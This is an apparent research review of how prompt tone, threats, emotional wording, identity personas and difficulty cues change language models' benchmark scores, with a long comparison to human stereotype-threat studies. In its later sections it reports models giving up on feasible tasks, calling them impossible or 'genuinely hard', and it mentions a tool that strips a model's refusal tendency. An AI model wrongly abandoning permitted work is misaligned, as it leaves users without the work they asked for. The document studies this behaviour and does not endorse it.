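All nine effects on GPQA are smaller than one standard error. The standard errors are only a rough guide, because they describe a single score, while each effect compares two scores on the same questions and takes the median over several models. All nine effects are negative, but they share the same baseline, so if the models were a little lucky on the baseline run, every framing would look harmful.

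The largest gain in programming, 3.6% with flattery, is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The 12.0% fall on TruthfulQA with the expert framing is three standard errors. If all 27 results were due to chance, the largest would typically be a little over two standard errors from zero, so this fall may be real. It also fits the evidence that expert personas can interfere with factual recall, although the framing also told the models how to write.

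The Llama models scored 18.1% higher when the prompt expressed urgency and 11.6% higher when it mentioned the user's late grandmother. The remark about the grandmother seems irrelevant to writing a Python program, and such gains probably come from chance or from changes in the form of the answers.

### Rudeness and threats

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that rude prompts made GPT-4o more accurate. It answered 84.8% of questions correctly with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. The test had only 50 questions, so the difference is two questions. In a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran a 50-question test again, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points.

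They also gave four models 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects, in seven tones ranging from flattery to threats. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The models had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. The same researchers repeated the experiment in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), but asked the models to show their reasoning first.

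| Model | Letter only: neutral (%) | Flattery | Threat | With reasoning: neutral (%) | Flattery | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 60.5 | 64.2 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 |

When the models answered with a single letter, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10. These effects are among the largest from an added remark in any recent test, and are far too large to be due to chance. When the models reasoned first, both differences shrank to about a point or less. Similarly, An and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning removed the small drop caused by a weak-student description.

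Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers also rewrote the remarks for the second experiment to make them similar in length. The new threat was that the model's environment would be "wiped and permanently terminated". The neutral condition changed too, from no added text to an instruction of about 20 words.

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that threats put a model into a defensive mode in which it uses up its reasoning on safety checks. They describe this as speculation, since nobody outside the companies can observe such a mode in these models. A simpler possibility is that the model sometimes responds to the hostility instead of the question, so its reply contains no answer letter to score. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would help decide between these explanations.

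For Gemini 2.5 Flash, threats raised accuracy by 1.3 points in the letter-only test, which the researchers found statistically significant. But they treated the ten repeated runs as their sample, so the significance test shows only that the difference would recur on the same 570 questions. In the test with reasoning, threats lowered the model's accuracy by 1.6 points. Users therefore have little reason to expect a benefit from threatening it.

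Some of the rude prompts tell the model that it is incapable without asking it to play a character, so they help fill a gap in the evidence on weak personas. The "very rude" remarks included "I know you are not smart, but try this." In the letter-only test, such remarks changed accuracy by −0.1 points in GPT-4o, +0.6 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, −3.9 in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and −4.4 in GPT-5-nano. The remarks also insulted the model, so the drops may come from hostility as much as from the low expectation.

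Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested one of these insults on more questions per subject. They gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 questions from six subjects in three versions: unchanged, with a very polite opening, and with the opening "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They compared the results question by question, which is the right way to draw conclusions about new questions.

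The insult lowered accuracy on philosophy questions by 3.1 points in GPT-4o mini and 3.2 in Llama 4 Scout, relative to the neutral prompt. These were two of only four significant differences among 54 comparisons, and chance alone would produce two or three. The overall direction of the differences is more informative. In the 36 comparisons between the insult and a kinder prompt, accuracy was higher with the kinder prompt 27 times and with the insult five times, though many of these comparisons reuse the same scores.

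Across the three humanities subjects combined, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower with the insulting prompt than with the neutral one (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1). The differences for the other two models were not significant. A drop of about one point would fit most of these results.

### Longer and shorter answers

Tone changed the length of the answers much more than their accuracy. In Kumar and Dobariya's experiment with reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite generated an average of 1,222 tokens per question after the neutral prompt and 2,195 after the polite one. Its accuracy was 88.2% with the neutral prompt and 87.7% with the polite one. Users who pay by the token would have paid far more for the polite version without getting more accurate answers.

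Some of the remarks included instructions about length. The rude remark told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately. After it, GPT-4o's answers were 17% shorter and its accuracy rose by 1.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were 9% shorter and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

The researchers examined 25 questions that Flash Lite got right after the neutral prompt and wrong after the rude one. In about 20 of these, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. On a physics question about launching an object from a moving truck, the model used 435 tokens after the rude prompt, applying the standard rule that 45 degrees gives the greatest range and ignoring the truck's speed. After the neutral prompt, it used 10,358 tokens to work out the range in full and got the right answer.

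This case suggests that a demand for haste can cut the reasoning short, but it doesn't explain the average result. Flash Lite's answers were 35% longer after the rude prompt than after the neutral one. It also answered only 17 fewer questions correctly after the rude prompt, so there must have been about eight questions that it got right after the rude prompt and wrong after the neutral one.

### Emotion before the question and inside it

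*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested sentences that express the user's own feelings, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", across six emotions and six benchmarks, including mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently. Making the wording stronger, from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry", had little further effect on medical questions.

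On GSM8K, putting the emotional sentence before the problem changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points in any of four models. Paraphrasing the problem itself lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Accuracy apparently depends more on the wording of the problem than on an added sentence that isn't needed to solve it.

*TEMPER* (2026) found a similar drop in performance when the whole problem was written in emotional language. The researchers rewrote mathematics and science questions in an emotional style without changing the underlying problems. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points across 18 models, with losses of 2 to 4 points even in the largest. When a model then rewrote the emotional versions in neutral language without seeing the originals, most of the lost accuracy usually came back, so the first rewriting is unlikely to have damaged the facts in the problems. Telling a model to ignore emotional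 language was much less reliable, helping two of the eight models tested and making the drop larger in five.

Encouragement still has little effect in these newer experiments. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that encouraging remarks written by people raised factual accuracy by 2.2%, while angry ones lowered it by 0.1%. Encouragement written by a language model raised it by 0.6%. Tone may matter more for qualities other than accuracy. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) rated 22,500 replies in three languages on qualities such as clarity and depth, and found that the effect of politeness depended on the model and the language.

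Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network on questions from the training part of each benchmark to pick one of the six emotions for each new question. On all five benchmarks, this did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and often better. Because the training questions were separate from the test questions, the result avoids the best-of-several problem. But it does not show that emotion caused the improvement, since a network might do just as well by choosing among six neutral wordings.

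### Trust and fear in coding agents

Multiple-choice questions leave a model little opportunity to work harder. An agent that searches a program for faults can decide how many files to open and when to stop, so encouragement might have more effect there. *Trust Over Fear* (2026) compared a system prompt that expressed trust in a coding agent, one that tried to frighten it, and a plain one. Over five runs, the agent took 74% more steps with the trusting prompt than with the plain one and found 25% more hidden faults. Results with the frightening prompt did not differ significantly from those with the plain one on any measure.

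But the trust prompt also contained a structured method for investigating problems. The extra steps and faults could come from that method, just as working instructions could explain some of the gains from long expert personas. Five runs are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of fear. A better test would give all three agents the same method and vary only the sentences about trust or fear.

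## The comparison with stereotype threat in people

A model that loses a few points after an insult looks a little like a student who does badly on a test after being reminded that others expect people like them to fail. Psychologists call this stereotype threat. Steele and Aronson (1995), in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, defined it as the risk of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group, and argued that worrying about it takes attention away from the test. Knowing that others might apply the stereotype is enough, even if the student doesn't believe it.

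### The original experiments

In the first experiment, 114 Black and White students at Stanford University had 30 minutes to solve 30 hard verbal problems. One group read that this was a "genuine test of your verbal abilities and limitations". A second group read that the researchers were studying how people solve problems and wouldn't evaluate anyone's ability. A third group read much the same description as the second, plus a request to take the test seriously as a challenge.

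All three groups also read that the test was very difficult and that they shouldn't expect to get many questions right. Steele and Aronson kept this warning constant to make expectations of success as equal as possible. In the terms used for models, everyone received the same difficulty label, and only the stated purpose of the test varied. The prompt "You are bad at mathematics" changes the expectation of success, which they tried to hold constant.

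The researchers adjusted the scores for students' earlier verbal SAT results, which averaged 592 for Black students and 632 for White students. After adjustment, Black students who thought the test measured ability got 42% of the questions they attempted right. The figure was 55% for Black students who thought it was a study of problem-solving, and 52% for White students given either description. But the key statistical test, of whether the description affected Black students more than White students, was not significant (p < 0.19). The result was closer to significance when the researchers left out the challenge group (p < 0.08).

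A second experiment, with 40 women in four groups of ten, gave a clearer result (p < 0.01). Black women who thought the test measured ability spent an average of 94 seconds on each of the first five questions, compared with 71 seconds for Black women given the other description. They finished about 12 of the 27 questions, compared with about 19. They didn't report more anxiety, more distracting thoughts or less effort, although Steele and Aronson thought the questionnaires might have been too insensitive or given too late.

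In a further experiment, the students only had to state their race on a form before the test. Aronson recalls in SPSP's *Stereotypes Often Impair Intellectual Performance* that this lowered Black students' scores but did not affect White students'.

These results adjust for SAT scores. Because the groups had different SAT averages, equal adjusted scores in the problem-solving condition don't imply equal raw scores. If the results are right, describing the test as a measure of ability widened an existing gap, but they don't show that the description caused the whole gap.

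### The replication record

Most later experiments were about women and mathematics. Researchers usually report the effect as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. When the effect is small, its standard error is roughly

$$SE(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With ten people in each, the standard error is 0.45, so d has to reach almost 0.9 to stand out from chance. Adjusting for earlier test scores helps, but small experiments can still detect only large effects. If journals then publish mainly the significant results, the published average will be too high.

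Two large studies avoided this problem by fixing their methods and analyses in advance. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (Flore, Mulder and Wicherts, 2018) tested 2,064 Dutch pupils, most aged 13 or 14, in their own classrooms. Half read that boys and girls had performed differently on the test, and half read that they had performed equally. *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens eight times, with 1,502 people in total. In the original experiment, women did worse on a mathematics test when told it measured gender differences.

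| Evidence | Women or girls tested | Effect of threat on their scores (d, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier meta-analyses, women and mathematics | Many studies | −0.24 to −0.48 (range of averages) |
| Earlier meta-analysis, schoolgirls | Many studies | −0.22 |
| Johns, Schmader and Martens | 45 | −0.82 (−1.45 to −0.18) |
| Flore and colleagues | 1,036 | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) |
| Stoevenbelt and colleagues | 822 | −0.006 (−0.15 to 0.14) |

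In the Dutch study, girls under threat answered 11.4 questions correctly on average, and the other girls answered 11.6. The effect was no larger among girls who cared more about mathematics, identified more strongly as girls or were more anxious about the subject, and it didn't appear on the harder questions. Few of these girls thought boys were better at mathematics, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the theory only requires people to know the stereotype, even if they don't believe it.

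A broader meta-analysis by Shewach, Sackett and Quint covered 212 experiments with over 10,000 adults and many kinds of stereotype. *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat…* (Dolan, 2019) reports that blatant statements, such as telling women that they usually do worse than men, had larger effects than subtle cues. The effect was smaller in experiments that resembled real high-stakes tests. Fewer than 10% of the experiments gave people an incentive to do well, so there is little evidence about such tests.

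Researchers have done less to replicate the original finding about race. Alston, Darity and colleagues repeated an earlier design at a historically Black university and found no effect, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a White man. But Black students may feel less exposed to the stereotype there than at Stanford. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* is a much larger test, planned for about 2,700 Black students at 27 sites in the United States, but it has no published result yet.

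In early 2026, the psychologist Mary Murphy defended the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a response to Michael Inzlicht, another researcher in the field. Murphy argues that stereotype threat is an experience, and that it lowers scores only if the person feels at risk of being stereotyped, the test has real stakes and the questions push the limits of their ability. Murphy also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's mathematics scores has declined over time, while the effects linked to race have persisted. Inzlicht replied with *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?* (2026).

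These conditions could explain some failed replications, but they are much more convincing when researchers state them before seeing the results. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the 2026 replication, requires this of the theory. Murphy's definition also complicates the comparison with language models, because an experience of threat, if a model could have one, is much harder to measure than a score.

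### Self-efficacy and expectancy effects

"You are bad at mathematics" describes an individual's ability, so it is closer to self-efficacy than to stereotype threat. Self-efficacy is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a person's belief that they can do what a particular task requires. People with low self-efficacy may try less hard or give up sooner, whatever group they belong to. Chen and colleagues based their encouraging and critical sentences on this idea. Self-efficacy and stereotype threat can overlap. Steele and Aronson cited Bandura when they suggested that threat might lower a student's expectations and so reduce effort.

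An expectancy effect starts with someone else's belief. In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, were about to make rapid progress. They reported that these pupils later gained more than their classmates on an intelligence test, mainly in the youngest classes. The pupils never heard the prediction, so it could only affect them through what the teachers did.

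Evaristo (2026), in *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations leads to…*, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 American teachers in which a prompt about high expectations made their comments on pupils' work more specific. In AI testing, the tester corresponds to the teacher. A tester who thinks the model is unlikely to succeed might write a careless prompt or stop after one attempt, which could lower the measured score even if the prompt contained no expectation.

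### Do the conditions for threat apply to a model?

Stereotype threat requires a person to belong to a stereotyped group. An ordinary chat model doesn't belong to any of the groups in these experiments, although a persona prompt can assign it to one. Models have, however, learned the stereotypes. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave ten open models pairs of English continuations, one that matched a stereotype and one that went against it. The models assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped continuation in 63% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference.

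Stereotype threat can affect people even if their group doesn't have a bad reputation in general. Aronson describes an experiment with White male engineering students who were very good at mathematics. Those who heard that the researchers wanted to know why Asian students are so gifted solved about 30% fewer problems. For a model, then, the most natural group may be language models themselves. People often write that chatbots can't count letters or do arithmetic, and an experimenter could tell a model that a test compares chatbots with humans, without asking it to adopt a persona.

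The theory also requires people to care about the subject. Steele (1997) argued that the threat is sharpest for those who identify with the field in which the stereotype applies. The evidence for this is mixed. Flore and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found larger effects among women who identified strongly with mathematics, and another that found larger effects among those who identified with it moderately. Post-training rewards a model for correct answers, but this doesn't show that the model has anything like self-respect that depends on them. A model might write that it cares about mathematics, but it could write the same thing when playing the role of a mathematician.

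Researchers can easily give a model a difficult test. In people, stereotype threat tends to do less harm on easy tests and sometimes raises scores, perhaps because people try harder to disprove the stereotype. But difficulty also matters in the mixture formula, so larger effects on harder questions would not by themselves favour stereotype threat as the explanation.

The last requirement is a mechanism by which the threat lowers scores. The usual candidates are anxiety and working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Someone trying to suppress worries has less of that store left for the problem. Flore and colleagues cite a study in which women under threat had higher blood pressure, but other experiments, including Steele and Aronson's, found no difference in anxiety.

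A remark can't raise a language model's heart rate, and ten words take up a negligible part of the text a model can process. The nearest equivalent to a distracting worry would be a reasoning model that uses part of its written reasoning to discuss the remark. With a tight token budget, that could leave too few tokens to finish the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 35% more after rude prompts in Kumar and Dobariya's experiment, but the researchers didn't establish that the extra text was about the insult. Counting the words a model writes about the remark would be a simple check.

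### Personas defined by social identity

The closest experiments on models assign them a gender, race, religion or disability. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 such personas and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming. One of their three instructions was "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." They also tested the persona "a human", which made no significant difference compared with using no persona.

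ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 35% relative to the human persona when it played a physically disabled or religious person. Its accuracy was significantly lower for the disabled persona than for an able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 datasets. Yet when asked directly, the model replied that physical disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

The woman persona had no significant drop, and its overall score was at the opposite end of the range from the disabled persona's. This result fits stereotype threat theory poorly, because women's test scores are the theory's most studied case. The result is not decisive, though, because the overall score covers many subjects that have no strong stereotype about women.

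In an early version of Zheng and colleagues' study of 162 roles, three older open models answered more accurately in male and gender-neutral roles than in female ones, according to The Decoder's *Gender neutral and male roles can improve LLM performance*. The article gives no figures for the gap. In the later version of the study, no role significantly improved accuracy over the question alone. Male roles therefore probably didn't raise accuracy, though female roles may have lowered it slightly.

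GPT-4-Turbo was less affected than ChatGPT-3.5. Gupta and colleagues found bias in 42% of its personas, compared with 80% for the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 and 100% for the November version. But they counted a persona as biased if its accuracy was significantly lower on even one set of questions. If each of 24 independent tests had a 2.5% chance of a false drop, a persona with no real effect would meet this criterion 46% of the time. Their tests may have been stricter than that, but the 42% figure is still weak evidence of how much accuracy GPT-4-Turbo lost.

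*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on multi-step tasks, such as playing cards, shopping online and managing files. The personas typically changed scores by only 2–5% on operating-system and database tasks. The largest changes were in the card game.

| Persona | GPT-4o mini, card game score (%) | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
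| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Cao and colleagues interpret such results as signs of human stereotypes, but the order of the scores doesn't fit any familiar stereotype. The White persona did worst in Qwen3 and best in DeepSeek-V3. The Asian persona lost 23 points in DeepSeek-V3, although Asian people are commonly stereotyped as good at such tasks.

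Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. Each persona came with an extra exchange in which the user assigned the role and the model agreed to help. The baseline had no such exchange, and adding one might have lowered the score whatever the role was. A "human" persona like the one Gupta and colleagues used would have controlled for this.

The results on household tasks look more like a stereotype. GPT-4o mini succeeded in about 46% of them with a male persona, 52% with no persona and 56% with a female persona. However, the published scores all differ by multiples of two points, which suggests that there were only 50 tasks. If so, the male and female personas differ by only five tasks, which could easily be chance. None of these models is a current frontier model, so it is unclear whether identity personas still affect the best ones.

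Two studies that varied the user's apparent identity are a separate matter, because their prompts changed how the request was worded and told the model nothing about itself. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), models scored lower on questions rewritten in the writing styles of various people. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found that nine computer-using agents all did worse on requests written in the voices of different users, with the smallest loss for expert users. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) uses the phrase "stereotype threat" differently, applying it to people who might be harmed by reading stereotypes in a model's output.

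### Acting out a stereotype

Gupta and colleagues told models to mirror a persona's abilities. If a model associates disability with low ability, it may have answered badly because it was following that instruction. In 58% of the disabled persona's errors, ChatGPT-3.5 declined to answer, typically giving the disability as the reason. The other 42% were wrong answers without an explicit excuse, which could be mistakes made in character or a real loss of accuracy.

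Unlike the model, Steele and Aronson's students tried to distance themselves from the stereotype, and they worked slowly on the questions instead of declining them. Their scores fell despite their efforts, whereas the model's score fell at least partly because it followed the prompt. The model's drop is still a problem for users because it reveals a learned stereotype, but it isn't evidence that worry kept a capable model from performing well.

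The two accounts make different predictions:

| Test | If the model is under threat | If the model is acting out a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Same persona and questions, but the prompt presents them as a measure of ability or as a study of problem-solving | Lower score only when they measure ability | Similar scores with both descriptions |
| Easy questions | Little or no loss | Losses wherever the character would supposedly fail |
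| Length and content of the working | Long working, with signs of distraction | Refusals, excuses and mistakes that suit the character |

Nobody seems to have run the first test on a model, though it could copy Steele and Aronson's design directly. Gupta and colleagues' results bear on the other two tests and mostly favour the acting explanation. One sign is the refusals, and another is that the model lost 64% of its accuracy on high-school world history under the disabled persona, even though that test is not very demanding for a model.

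They found that instructions such as "don't make stereotypical assumptions" had little or no effect. This fits poorly with the acting account, because an actor should be able to follow a new direction. However, the prompt still contained the original instruction to mirror the persona, which may have outweighed the new one. Repeating the experiment with a plain "You are a physically disabled person" and no mention of abilities would help settle this.

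### Is the analogy worth keeping?

The best argument for keeping the comparison is that psychologists have already worked out useful experiments. Steele and Aronson held the stated difficulty constant, compared people of similar prior ability, and recorded speed and unfinished questions as well as accuracy. Few of the prompt experiments did all of this. The comparison also suggests hypotheses that researchers might otherwise miss, such as the idea that telling a model what a test is for could matter more than telling it the test is hard.

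The replication record also shows that an effect can shrink when a study is repeated. The stereotype threat effect was −0.82 in a study of 45 women but −0.006 in a replication with 822. Similarly, the advantage of rude prompts nearly vanished when Dobariya and Kumar repeated their test.

The analogy is weakened because two of the four conditions have no clear counterpart in a model, and because the largest direct tests have not found the effect people would most naturally cite, the one on women's mathematics scores. Calling the effect stereotype threat also implies that a model with a low score has a higher ability that reassurance would bring out. That is sometimes true, but a tester has to show it by getting the higher score. Role-play and inferred skill can explain the known drops without assuming any anxiety, so stereotype threat is more useful for designing experiments on models than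 for explaining their results.

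## Hard tasks, unsolved problems and giving up early

Wording in a prompt can also lower a score by changing how much work a model does. A model that replies "this problem is open" and stops will fail, even if a few hours of work would have produced a proof. If it treats a tricky problem as routine, it may stop after a few lines and get the answer wrong. The mixture formula doesn't account for effort, so it covers neither case.

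The simplest way to add effort is to split success into two factors:

$$P(\text{solved}) = a \times p$$

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model makes a serious attempt, and *p* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Suppose a model dismisses an unsolved problem in nine runs out of ten and solves it in 20% of the others. Its measured success rate is *a* × *p* = 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. A sentence that made it try every time would raise the rate to 20% without making it better at mathematics. On a school problem, which the model always attempts, the same sentence would not change the rate. By this formula, statements about difficulty should matter most for tasks a model would otherwise decline.

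### Difficulty labels and the length of reasoning

A direct test would give a model the same questions with "this is easy", "this is hard", "this is unsolved" or no label, then compare its accuracy and the length of its reasoning. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest prompt is one of the comparison prompts in *Think How to Think* (2025), a paper about reasoning models that write too much. It tells the model to "think quickly if you find it easy" and otherwise to take its time, so the model judges the difficulty itself instead of being given a label.

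Models usually write more on harder questions, even when the prompt doesn't label their difficulty. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, reports that token use grew roughly exponentially with difficulty and essentially every model wrote longer reasoning on harder tasks. The token count includes the question, so longer questions may account for some of the growth.

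*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes a less consistent pattern. It compares two models on questions that both found hard and questions that only one found hard. A model that recognised difficulty should write more on questions that were hard for both than on questions that were hard only for the other model, but sometimes it wrote less. The two results are compatible, because average response length across many models can rise with difficulty even if some models stop early on the questions furthest beyond them.

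Response length is also an imperfect sign of how hard a question is for a model. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, may reach the right answer early and then keep exploring alternatives.

Stopping too soon should lower accuracy more on hard questions than on easy ones, because answers to hard questions depend more on the model's written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers corrupted a model's written reasoning and let the model continue to an answer. Models still reached the right answer on easy questions, but on hard ones they followed the written steps even when those were wrong.

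### Internal signals of difficulty

A model can adjust its effort to a question's difficulty only if it has some estimate of that difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) looked for such an estimate in 60 models. They trained probes, like the one Karvonen used for chess skill, on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

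The rank correlation between a probe's estimate of difficulty and the difficulty for human contestants reached 0.88 on competition mathematics problems and 0.81 on programming contest problems. On school mathematics problems, whose difficulty was rated by how often other language models solved them, the correlation reached only 0.58.

The researchers conclude that models represent what people find hard better than what language models find hard. If so, a model might rate a problem as hopeless because people have failed to solve it, even when the model could. But the three sets contain different questions, and school problems probably vary less in difficulty, so they would be harder to rank no matter who rated them.

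Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether the signal affects performance by shifting the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy" or "hard" while it solved problems from MATH500, a standard mathematics benchmark. The strongest shift towards "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every difficulty. Shifts towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems.

The experiment may have repaired a fault in one very small model without making it any more willing to try, so it may not be evidence that a sense of difficulty holds a model back. In the published example, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, and the shift towards "easy" stopped the repetition. Outputs generally became shorter and contained more code. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives another reason for caution. It reports that researchers could detect from a model's activations how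 far an answer depended on the written reasoning, but could not reliably change that dependence by shifting the activations.

### Long puzzles and routine problems

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The researchers analysed 25 responses per model at each size and let the models write up to 64,000 tokens.

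The models at first reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew. Then accuracy fell to nearly zero, and around that point the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that the models stopped because they would not write out such long solutions. Faced with ten disks, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". It was possible, since at about ten tokens per move, the 1,023 moves would take some 10,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the limit. At that rate, the list of moves would first exceed the limit at 13 disks.

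Unwillingness can't easily explain the whole collapse, though. Accuracy also collapsed on the other puzzles, some of which have short solutions. Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places, takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with 2n checkers, so ten checkers need only 35 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also removed responses that did not follow the requested format, which included the sequence of moves. This probably excluded some outright refusals but would have kept incomplete or wrong lists of moves.

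Goedecke also tried to make a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters more willing, using a tool that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. The model then attempted the eight-disk puzzle but failed about halfway through. In the formula, a had risen while p was still close to zero. Goedecke adds that it is hard to tell a model that wrongly treats a thousand lines as impossible from one that has some information about its real output limit.

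A model may make the opposite error on problems that look familiar. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0%, compared with 91.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra. On the problems it failed, Fable 5.1 typically stopped reasoning well before its output limit and gave a complete but wrong answer. The researchers suggest it may have reasoned too little about problems it treated as routine.

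They offer this only as a possibility, and the evidence for it is thin. A model also tends to stop early on problems it solves, so one would have to compare how long it reasons on right and wrong answers. The gap between the two Claude models is 11 problems, each model had one try at each problem, and the two ran with different effort settings and output limits. A more direct test would add "this is harder than it looks" to the prompt and check whether Fable 5.1 reasoned for longer and made fewer mistakes.

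### The attack on seven-round AES

Models have been reported to give up early on research problems, where a serious attempt can take days. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one case involving the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. Its 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure the full cipher is.

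A researcher at Anthropic built a harness in which Claude Mythos Preview could propose ideas and test them, then asked it to improve on the best known attack. At first Claude would not engage with the problem. It ended one run by writing that AES with five or six rounds "is just genuinely hard", and another by saying that it had found nothing because AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence".

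The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve", so they don't try, and that they need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote the harness so that it called for new ideas, and found some that would help against six rounds. The researcher next asked why it didn't attack seven rounds, and sent three more substantive messages over the following days:

- A few hours later, Claude was still looking for simple attacks. The researcher wrote that the model was as intelligent as a good top researcher and that the goal was to find new attacks.
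- The next morning, Claude wanted to switch to a different cipher. The researcher told it to keep the target and find something worth publishing.
- That night, the researcher repeated that the aim was hard findings and not "low hanging fruit".

Three days later, Claude found the main idea, which it called the Möbius Bridge. At one stage, the previous best attack had to try 256 values and look each one up in a huge table. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the new attack doesn't have to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with several other improvements the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster. It doesn't threaten real systems, because it applies to only seven of the ten rounds and needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The work cost about $100,000 and used a billion output tokens. Two people then needed nearly a month to convince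 themselves that the attack was correct.

Only part of what the researcher wrote was expectation framing. In the first message, the researcher described pessimism as a common fault in models, and in a later one praised the model's ability. But the researcher also defined the task, ruling out a change of cipher and making clear that a minor improvement would not be enough. A new human colleague might have needed the same guidance, since it isn't clear from "improve on the best attack" how ambitious to be.

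In the other main result in Anthropic's post, Claude found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, using several agents that could exchange messages. Two agents investigated the key idea. The first rejected it too early as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work. This second attempt had the effect that people usually attribute to encouragement. The human operator mostly gave advice about project management.

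### The cycle double cover prompt

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. Graphs are networks of points joined by edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. For the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because each edge borders two faces.

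Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that all it took was telling the AI not to give up. The full prompt, published as OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, does tell the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem "before even thinking of returning or giving up". It also tells the model to assume "that a complete affirmative proof exists" and adds "do not answer that it is open".

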